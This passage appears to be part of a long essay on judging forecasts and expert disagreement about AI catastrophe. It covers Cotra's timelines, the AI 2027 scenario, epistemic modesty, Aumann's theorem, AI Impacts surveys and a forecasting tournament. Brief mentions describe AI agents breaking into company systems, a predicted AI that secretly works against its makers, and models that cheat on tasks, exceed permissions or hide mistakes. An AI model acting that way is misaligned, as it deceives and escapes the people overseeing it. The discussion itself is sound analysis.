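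The most serious objection was that people who make no bold claims have no failures to find. One critic argued that anyone who explores a new subject will have a mixed record, and that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before almost everyone else. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker but said that whether his numbers were reliable was a separate question. The first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because he needed less evidence than other people.

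Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't shown how to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience, and that his main conclusion needed more support. He thought he might remove one of the lesser examples. He still believed the record suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

That seems a fair reading of limited evidence. A reader who accepts it should lower Yudkowsky's 95%, but has no reason to lower it to zero. The same goes for his confidence in other fields. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Yudkowsky was far too sure of several philosophical views, but argued that some of them were less absurd than his critic claimed. The commenter added that many professional philosophers are overconfident too.

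### Forecasts that were too cautious

A review of track records should include failures on both sides. Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", put the median date for transformative AI around 2050.

Cotra used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to guess how much it would take to train an equally capable AI. She compared the training with several natural processes. A child's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and the brains of all our ancestors together performed perhaps 10⁴¹. She then estimated when somebody could afford the computation, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and better algorithms.

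Cotra's forecast erred most on algorithms, assuming that improvements would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. A later study of language models by the research group Epoch AI put the halving time at about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

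People were still arguing about the forecast in 2026. One defender pointed out that Cotra had found only one study of algorithmic progress to use. A critic answered that she listed about five changes when she revised her dates in 2022, and that none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The critic concluded that a reasonable version of the 2020 model could have given an earlier date. When Yudkowsky complained about her report in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he also cited Carlsmith's report as an example of bad thinking about ruin. He had attacked Cotra's whole method in 2021, arguing that an AI need not use computation the way a brain does, but he declined to name a year himself.

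A forecaster who doesn't name a year is hard to score, and even a named median can mislead. In 2020 Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050, but she also gave a chance of roughly 15% that it would arrive by 2036. If it does, someone who said 40% in 2020 will have done better, but will have given it only 2.7 times the probability Cotra did, which is a smaller difference than comparing "2050" with "soon" suggests.

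Sceptics who flatly predicted what AI would never do have a worse track record. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, who had bet that the world would not end, saw ChatGPT get a D on one of his economics exams. He bet Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. OpenAI's next model got an A on the same exam within two months. Caplan had won all 23 of his previous public bets that had been settled, but those bets were on other subjects.

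### AI 2027 so far

Daniel Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before he wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story up to 2026 that anticipated the popularity of chatbots and American limits on AI chip exports. That record gave readers some reason to take the new scenario seriously.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the forecasting model behind it. The model used the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take people. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the starting point hardly matters. An AI that needs ten doublings to reach the target takes 29 months, and one that starts with tasks a million times shorter, and so needs 30 doublings, takes 43.

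titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave much support to a curve like this, and also found places where the computer code didn't match the published description. The scenario's authors accepted some of the errors and changed the model, but they defended the idea that progress would accelerate. Their defence has some force, because AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress. But the model had assumed most of its striking conclusion, so running it thousands of times on a computer added little evidence.

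AI progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model that August scored about 75%, and none passed 80% until November. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

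Not all the authors had expected the events to happen on schedule. Kokotajlo's median date at publication was 2028, and some of the others had later medians. Around the end of 2025, the authors moved their forecasts for fully automated programming to about 2030 or later, and in spring 2026 they moved them earlier.

By late 2026 the scenario's general direction looked right. AI agents were in wide use, and some had broken into real companies' systems. The scenario also predicted public hostility to AI by then. It was less accurate about politics and business. It described one company well ahead of its rivals, but several remain close together. Nor did it include company leaders asking for a slower pace while the White House called AI takeover a hoax. Its most important predictions, including an AI that secretly works against its makers, are for 2027 and later.

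### What a record on timelines says about catastrophe

If AI of the kind Carlsmith described were certain to exist before 2070, his estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 8%, and Soares's from 69% to 81%. Almost all of their disagreement would remain, because little of it is about when such AI will arrive. A perfect record of forecasting AI's abilities is a reason to trust a forecaster on that first premise, but the other premises depend on what goals AI will have and whether people can correct it.

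The speed of AI progress and the dangers of AI are partly related subjects. Somebody who has understood how AI develops may also understand how it fails, and someone who repeatedly said AI would never do things it soon did should be less confident in ruling out ways it could harm us. But a person can be right about speed for the wrong reasons. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cotra's late date, yet in 2008 he had expected a small team with modest computers to make the breakthrough, whereas very large companies with enormous data centres have made most of the progress so far.

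Forecasts of how AI behaves would be a better test. Before a company releases a model, advocates and sceptics could each predict how often it will cheat on a task, exceed its permissions or hide a mistake, and whether a fix that worked on the previous model will still work. The answers would be known within months, and there could be hundreds of such questions, enough to show who is overconfident. A good record would still not prove that someone could predict the behaviour of an AI capable of taking control, but it would be relevant to the premises on which Carlsmith and Soares disagreed most.

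## When to defer to experts and when to judge the argument

Hardly anyone has a long record of predicting how AI systems behave, so a reader can't choose whom to trust about AI catastrophe by counting successful forecasts. She can judge the arguments herself or adopt the opinion of people who know more, and rationalists have defended both approaches.

### When the speaker's standing stops mattering

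In his December 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky made the case for judging the argument. He imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first, a listener should believe the geologist more readily. But suppose both then give full technical cases that are equally good. If the listener confirms the references and can follow all the reasoning, the geologist's fame should now make very little difference.

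Yudkowsky explained this with a causal chain. When a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who come across them tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence of arguments that the listener hasn't seen, and it stops being useful to him once he has seen them all. Yudkowsky compared this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, but should raise it to 90% on learning that the sprinkler is on, at which point it no longer matters whether it is night. Probability theorists say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

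The result holds only for a listener who has the whole argument and can assess each step as well as the expert. Yudkowsky admitted that this never quite happens. Experts are more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and some steps take decades of experience to judge. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, added in the comments that people rarely publish everything that convinced them, even when their audience could follow it.

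Suppose half the arguments in a large set are sound and each of the others has one fatal flaw. An expert correctly judges 90% of each kind. A reader never imagines a flaw that isn't there, but she may miss a real one.

| Share of fatal flaws the reader can spot | Credence that an argument is sound if she finds no flaw | If an expert then rejects it | If an expert then accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
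| 30% | 59% | 14% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that the flaws a layperson misses are no harder than the others for the expert to spot. If she can spot 30% of flaws, she should give the expert's verdict much more weight than her own failure to find a mistake. She can ignore the expert only if she would catch every flaw herself.

Readers often don't know which row of the table applies to them. A later commenter on the essay observed that popular cranks are good at making an audience feel competent and often explain their ideas better than the experts do. The case for AI risk is mostly in plain English, so an intelligent reader can follow it in an afternoon, but it is much harder to notice what it leaves out.

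### Epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty is the view that people should lean heavily toward informed opinion, even when they read the arguments differently. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong version, in which people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally competent person.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion of one tree, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows how good they both are, so his best estimate is 60%. Over thousands of such trees, he would make smaller errors this way than by always siding with the same person. Lewis thought that Adam should also say 60%. If Adam stays closer to 80% because the shape of the leaves seems so convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they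 are already the reason for his 80%. When one person is much more expert than the other, Lewis thought that the expert's estimate should not be adjusted toward the other person's, just as nobody who can read an atomic clock should adjust its time toward a sundial's.

Averaging people's estimates is only a rule of thumb, as Lewis showed with an example from the programmer Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins, and two people each see a different coin land heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. The average is 50%, but anyone who had seen tails would have said zero, so once they hear each other's estimates, both should be certain that both coins are heads. Similarly, if ten people each put the risk from AI at 10%, each for a different, unrelated reason, the right estimate may be well above 10%. If all ten got the figure from the same book, their estimates should count more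 like one opinion than ten.

Modest people can also mislead one another. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's estimate of 80%, and announces her new figure. If Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages it with theirs, he also arrives at 60%. The three original estimates average 53%, but Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times because Beatrice's new figure already includes it. Lewis therefore recommended keeping two credences, one based on a person's own reading of the evidence and another that takes everyone's opinion into account. People should usually announce the first and act on the second.

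Even if everyone deferred to experts, researchers could still make discoveries, because they could pursue ideas they thought were probably wrong. In the forum discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader described simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one person at a time. The more each person relied on the average of the earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

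Lewis thought that effective altruists and rationalists were too quick to overrule experts in other fields and too deferential to a few leaders of their own. If he was right, a hundred community members who repeat Yudkowsky's opinion on AI add little support to it.

### Disagreement between equals

In philosophy, epistemic peers are two people who are equally good at judging a question. Elga (2006) argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* that peers should give each other's conclusions equal weight. He imagined two friends who watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them were 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would conclude that her friend had been wrong about 70 times and was the worse judge. Elga thought it was absurd that she could conclude this without ever having seen an official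 result.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, asked what evidence a person may use to decide who has made the mistake. Two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first can't reason that the answer is $43 and so her friend must be wrong, because that assumes what they are disagreeing about. She should consider the two answers about equally likely. But if her friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, she can keep her own answer, because comparing a share with the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic.

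By Christensen's standard, advocates and sceptics need a reason independent of the dispute to discount each other's judgment, such as a bad record on similar questions. An advocate can't dismiss sceptics by saying that anyone who understood the danger would be worried, and a sceptic can't call advocates irrational on the grounds that the danger is obviously absurd.

In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objected that if only opinions count, two people who have both reasoned badly could make their beliefs reasonable just by splitting the difference. He thought the original evidence should still count, which would favour whichever person had read it correctly. This is a plausible account of what each of them ought to believe, but it is less useful as advice, because the one who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly.

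Elga admitted that his view settles few deep disputes. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't consider her a peer on abortion. If Ann sets all the related questions aside, she has no clear basis for judging Beth's reliability. People who disagree about AI catastrophe often also disagree about how minds work, how far training shapes an AI's goals and how well governments learn from accidents, so they tend to defer to people who already share their outlook. A donor with no settled opinion on any of this is more like Oliver, and has less excuse for ignoring either side.

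The equal weight view is also awkward to apply to itself because, as Weatherson pointed out, able philosophers reject it. Christensen told the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM that he suspected he was slightly more confident in this kind of view than it allowed.

### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. If two people have the same prior, and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if their evidence is completely different. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people have common knowledge of their credences if they tell each other what they are and trust each other.

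In his illustration, two people start with the same ignorance about how biased a coin is, and each privately tosses it once. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the one who gets tails puts it at one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as a version of another of Aumann's examples shows. Somebody draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, at random, and the claim is that the card is A or D. Ruth learns only whether it is one of the first two cards or one of the last two. Sam learns only whether it is D. If the card is A, Ruth's credence is 50% and Sam's is one third. Ruth can work out Sam's credence because she knows the card isn't D, and Sam can work out hers because it would be 50% for either pair. But Sam doesn't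 know that Ruth knows his credence, because the card could be C for all he knows, and then she couldn't rule out D.

Once Sam says "one third", Ruth knows the card is not D. If it were C, she would now be certain the claim was false. Instead she repeats "50%", so Sam learns the card is A or B and also moves to 50%.

The proof starts with all the situations that fit what has become common knowledge. Ruth's credence in the claim is the same in every one, so it must equal the claim's overall probability across all of them. The same is true of Sam's. They started with the same prior and are considering the same situations, so their credences are equal.

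Real people rarely meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann used but did not state in the theorem, including common knowledge that both people share the prior and update it correctly. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. But *Aumann-agreement is common* points out that people who trust each other reach this kind of agreement all the time. When a man's wife tells him that the chemist is shut, he believes her, and nobody thinks of it as resolving a disagreement.

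*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reports that later researchers had relaxed most of Aumann's assumptions, but not the shared prior, without losing his result. Cowen and Hanson suspect that people mostly disagree because each assumes, without much evidence, that he reasons better than others. In a survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this assumption when others make it, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break the standards they apply to everyone else, usually without realising it.

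They also described a way to detect the problem. John says a passing car was six years old, and Mary, who also saw it, says it was three. In practice, Mary can predict that John's next answer will still be above three. If he had learned all he could from her answer, she could not predict whether his next one would be higher or lower than hers. People who have argued about AI for years can nearly always predict whether an opponent's estimate will be higher or lower than their own.

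Cowen and Hanson had no reliable cure for self-deception. They listed possible signs of it, such as self-interest, strong emotion and an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments, but warned that people would emphasise whichever signs made their opponents look worse. In the dispute over AI, for example, one side talks about charity salaries and the other about company shares.

### When a whole field may be wrong

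In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argued that people should ask whether a field's incentives make its consensus reliable before they defer to it. Anyone who knows that a large company's shares are overpriced can profit by betting against them, so an amateur who thinks he has noticed this is probably wrong. Betting against an overpriced house is much harder, so house prices can stay too high even if many people know it. Central bankers don't get rich by choosing a better policy, so Yudkowsky felt entitled to believe some economics bloggers who said that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. He reported that when the bank changed course, output went from falling to growing by 2.3%.

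The growth figures are weaker support than he thought. Japan's economy also grew in 2010 and 2012, before the main policy change in 2013, and it hardly grew in 2014, when the government raised the sales tax. The bloggers may still have been right about the policy.

The more general objection is that anyone can explain away experts who disagree with him. A homeopath can say that doctors reject his remedies because drug companies pay for medical research. Lewis thought such people must also answer "How are you better?" Suppose economists are right 80% of the time on some kind of question, and an amateur is right 55% of the time. If the amateur shows that bad incentives lower the economists' accuracy to 65%, he has discovered something real about economics, but he should still defer to them.

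Lewis also distinguished a field that is wrong from a field that barely exists. Experts on public health know a great deal about smoking but often much less about nicotine alone, so an outsider might catch up with them on nicotine fairly quickly. The early Singularity Institute is better defended on these grounds because, as Karnofsky learned after 2013, many AI researchers had never studied its argument closely enough to reject it. The defence is weaker now that many capable people have spent years on the subject.

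Incentives could distort the opinions of both sides in the dispute over AI. But neither company engineers nor safety researchers have much reason to be wrong about how much computing power a training run used. A reader can distrust people on questions where their interests could bias them and still learn from them about everything else.

### Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

Someone who defers to experts still has to choose which ones. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, but most don't study what a much more capable system would do. Alignment researchers do study that, but many chose the field because they were already afraid of the risks. Professional forecasters have track records on wars and elections but often have little technical knowledge. Historians, economists and others who study technology and society know how people have handled earlier dangers, which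 may or may not resemble this one. These groups give widely different answers in surveys and forecasting tournaments, so the choice of experts partly determines the conclusion.

Lewis gave two examples of how hard it is to know when to defer to specialists. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have said that nobody could make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. The physicists working on the atomic bomb would have disagreed, and they were right. In the second example, most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on arguments about God, believe in God. Lewis discounted these specialists because religious people are more likely to choose the subject. Advocates of AI safety tend to see alignment researchers as like the physicists, while critics see them as like the philosophers of religion.

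Lewis suggested judging which comparison fits by looking at who changes their mind when the groups talk to each other and at what well-informed third parties decide. The evidence on AI is mixed. Karnofsky grew more worried as he learned more about the field. Most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by MIRI's research, but they were judging one group's work and not the danger from AI.

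A reader can also divide the question and consult different people about each part. According to Lewis, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration space travel required. But only the rocket scientists were experts on whether anyone could produce it. With Carlsmith's six premises, a reader might ask machine learning researchers whether people can afford to build such AI, economists whether companies will want to, and political scientists how governments would respond to a first disaster. Mostly alignment researchers have studied whether making it safe is especially hard, so how people enter the field matters most for that question.

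Suppose a thousand students hear the argument for AI risk, and 200 find it convincing if it is right and 100 if it is wrong. Alignment groups hire only people who are convinced, and AI companies hire only people who are not. A survey would then find every alignment researcher worried and every company engineer calm whether or not the argument was right, so its likelihood ratio would be one. The share of students who were convinced before any of them chose a job would be useful evidence, but nobody recorded it.

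Selection is much less complete in reality, since AI companies employ many people who fear what they are building. Opinions that don't match a person's career are more informative, like an advocate's statements against their own side. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, before he began to warn in 2023 that it might escape human control. That year, alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI would be fairly easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. Readers should count changes of mind in both directions, but newspapers are more likely to report that a famous scientist has become frightened.

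### Arguments one can't fault

People sometimes refuse to accept a conclusion even though they can't find a flaw in the argument for it. Scott Alexander defended this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in January 2013. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and so on through several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

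He reasoned that if false arguments in some field convinced him as often as true ones, being convinced was no evidence that an argument was true, and he should keep his prior. He thought most people were better off doing this most of the time, because otherwise any clever swindler could talk them into anything. Even the cleverest people he knew, who had no good answer to Pascal's mugging, didn't live as if they accepted it.

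Alexander recognised that someone who never accepts a strange argument will never discover that a basic belief is wrong, so a society needs a few people who take such arguments seriously. Everyone else depends on those people and would hear about a real danger late.

A reader can keep their prior without dismissing the claim. Alexander wrote that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that an argument against mainstream ancient history was right, but his reasoning doesn't justify going that far. A small chance of being wrong about the Bronze Age hardly matters, but a reader who keeps a 5% prior for an AI catastrophe still has good reason to worry.

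His solution is harder to use for AI because the field has no settled body of professors to defer to. A reader can still repeat his experiment by reading the best argument for AI risk, then the best reply, then the answer to that reply. If each one completely convinces her until she reads the next, she should trust her own judgement of these arguments very little. She has some reason to trust it more if she can say which objections still hold after the replies.

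### A donor with divided experts

Suppose a donor has $10,000 and has read a strong case that AI could kill everyone. She can't find the flaw, and the experts she consults disagree. Before she read anything, she would have put the risk at 5%. She might combine what she has learned like this, using her own rough guesses for the likelihood ratios:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
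|---|---|---|
| She finds the argument convincing, though committed advocates might well have produced a convincing one anyway | 1.5 | 7% |
| Nearly all the alignment researchers she asks are worried, as they probably would be in any case | 1.1 | 8% |
| Many machine learning researchers who entered the field for other reasons have become worried | 2 | 15% |
| Most of the historians and economists she asks are calm, though few have studied the technology | 0.7 | 11% |

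She can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the machine learning researchers became worried because they read the same case she did, she has counted that case twice. If she leaves the researchers out, her estimate is about 6%.

The exact risk may not affect her decision. If mosquito nets save a life for every $5,000, her $10,000 would save two people. Suppose a safety charity asks her to put the money towards a $1 billion research programme that would reduce the danger by a hundredth of its size. With 8 billion people at risk and an 11% chance of disaster, her 1/100,000 share of the funding would save 88 lives on average. The research would save more lives than the nets unless the risk is below 0.25%, and almost all the experts she consulted would put it higher.

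But she has accepted the charity's own estimate of what the programme would achieve. If the programme would remove less than about one part in 4,400 of an 11% risk, the nets are better, and she can't judge whether it would remove that much from what she has learned about the size of the danger. She could ask the charity for its three most useful results so far, then ask engineers who have never taken its money whether they use any of them.

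## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about expert disagreement

In surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI has been 5%. Anyone who looks up expert opinion on the subject will probably find this figure, and advocates often cite the surveys to show that their fears are respectable. The question has become so standard that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported the answers of 241 language models to it. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% mostly reflects what people had already said about the risk.

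### What AI Impacts asked

Katja Grace has led four of these surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and about 21% replied. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the respondents gave a 5% chance that machines able to do everything people do would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". About 17% of some 4,300 researchers replied to the 2022 survey.

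*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third and largest survey. In October 2023 the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon.

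The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept the old question about extremely bad outcomes and added questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one of the added questions.

| What people gave a probability for | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
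| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

The answers are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the third row should not be higher than the second, but its median is twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as the earthquake did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on floods. The first row also looks too low. It assumes that extremely capable machines will exist, which should make disaster more likely, yet its mean was the lowest in 2023. That question asked people to divide 100% among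 five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and seeing the other four may have lowered the number they gave to "extremely bad".

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

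The largest known effect of this kind comes from a study of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction. The institute told some participants the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them for the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who received the ordinary question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace doubts that the same problem explains her results, because a researcher who privately thinks the risk is one in a million would presumably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reason to think her respondents meant what they wrote, but it doesn't show that they would still have answered 5% after seeing the odds of other rare events.

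### Turning the answers into a headline

In 2023, 38% of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, cites this figure as evidence of a broad consensus that the threat is serious. The paper describes the survey question accurately, but the figure doesn't distinguish respondents who answered 10% from those who answered 90%.

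Other results from the same survey support the opposing side. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up than wanted it to slow down. But 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

The share of respondents above a threshold can also change a lot while the median stays the same. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That share was lower the following year, but the median was 5% both times, so a newspaper could have reported either a sharp fall in alarm or no change.

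### Who replied, and who paid

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported researchers' complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction, and objected that some required him to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI might kill people. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, and suspected that respondents were mostly junior or keen to be heard.

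The response rate was 15%, so the people who didn't reply could in theory have changed any of the results. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 17% instead of 38%.

Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. In their invitation, they described the survey as being about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they got to the alarming questions. They also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, so Mitchell was partly right about junior researchers. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply, but academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5%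 for extinction.

Their best test looked at respondents with little interest in the subject. Those who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have filled in the survey to spread a warning. People who had thought about it a lot gave 9%, either because thinking about AI makes people worry or because worried people think about it more. This makes it hard to attribute the median to committed activists, though it can't rule out that people who found the subject silly didn't respond.

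Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that she has little reason to please a funder because money for this work is easy to find, and that much of the funding went to respondents, to persuade a wider range of people to answer. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning suggests that people can be biased without deliberately trying to please a funder. A stronger defence is that AI Impacts published the questions and the anonymised answers, so anyone can reanalyse them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also published a peer-reviewed version in October 2025. Neither step answers Dietterich's objection to the choice of questions.

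### Newer surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% for extinction, because a catastrophe could be much less severe. The study's examples included more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

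The choice of respondents can affect the results as much as the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are unlikely to be typical. In February 2026, 59 people at a private meeting for leaders of work on extinction risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

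In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. The survey, first described in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), included a different sort of question, which was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggested they were not. The headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) made a stronger claim.

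The headline is wrong, because people can have more than one worry. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation, which is happening already, as their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London team's response rate was only 4%, according to Grace, who has an obvious interest in the comparison. Their result is still evidence against the claim that AI researchers think about little except extinction.

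### A tournament for changing minds

Surveys may record opinions formed in a few seconds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts months to defend their opinions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events.

The participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers combined them in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw another team's forecasts and reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Nobody could pay a prize in 2100 for a correct forecast of extinction, so on the distant questions participants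 could earn money by predicting each other's answers. This gave them a reason to take those questions seriously, but it may also have rewarded them for guessing the conventional view.

By the end of the tournament, the median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Neither group had moved much toward the other after months of discussion with money at stake.

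Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments and had too little time to absorb them while answering dozens of other questions. Samotsvety, another forecasting group with an excellent record, had put the risk far higher than the superforecasters did. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but warned that the two groups had answered somewhat different questions.

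### Scoring the first answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts and shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
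| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to one. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four, so they are far from independent, and the real advantage could be as small as three to one.

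The experts also expected faster change on other subjects. They predicted that by 2024 machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. The superforecasters predicted about half as much, and the true figure was 0.01 million tonnes. The experts' optimism about technology therefore made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

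This scoring can't show who is right about extinction, because little of that dispute is about how fast AI will improve, as Carlsmith's premises showed. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their opinions about the long-term risks. Either those opinions depend on a different skill or 38 questions are too few to reveal the connection.

Forecasters have since become less surprised by AI's benchmark scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that a set of forecasts for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care.

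### Eight weeks on one disagreement

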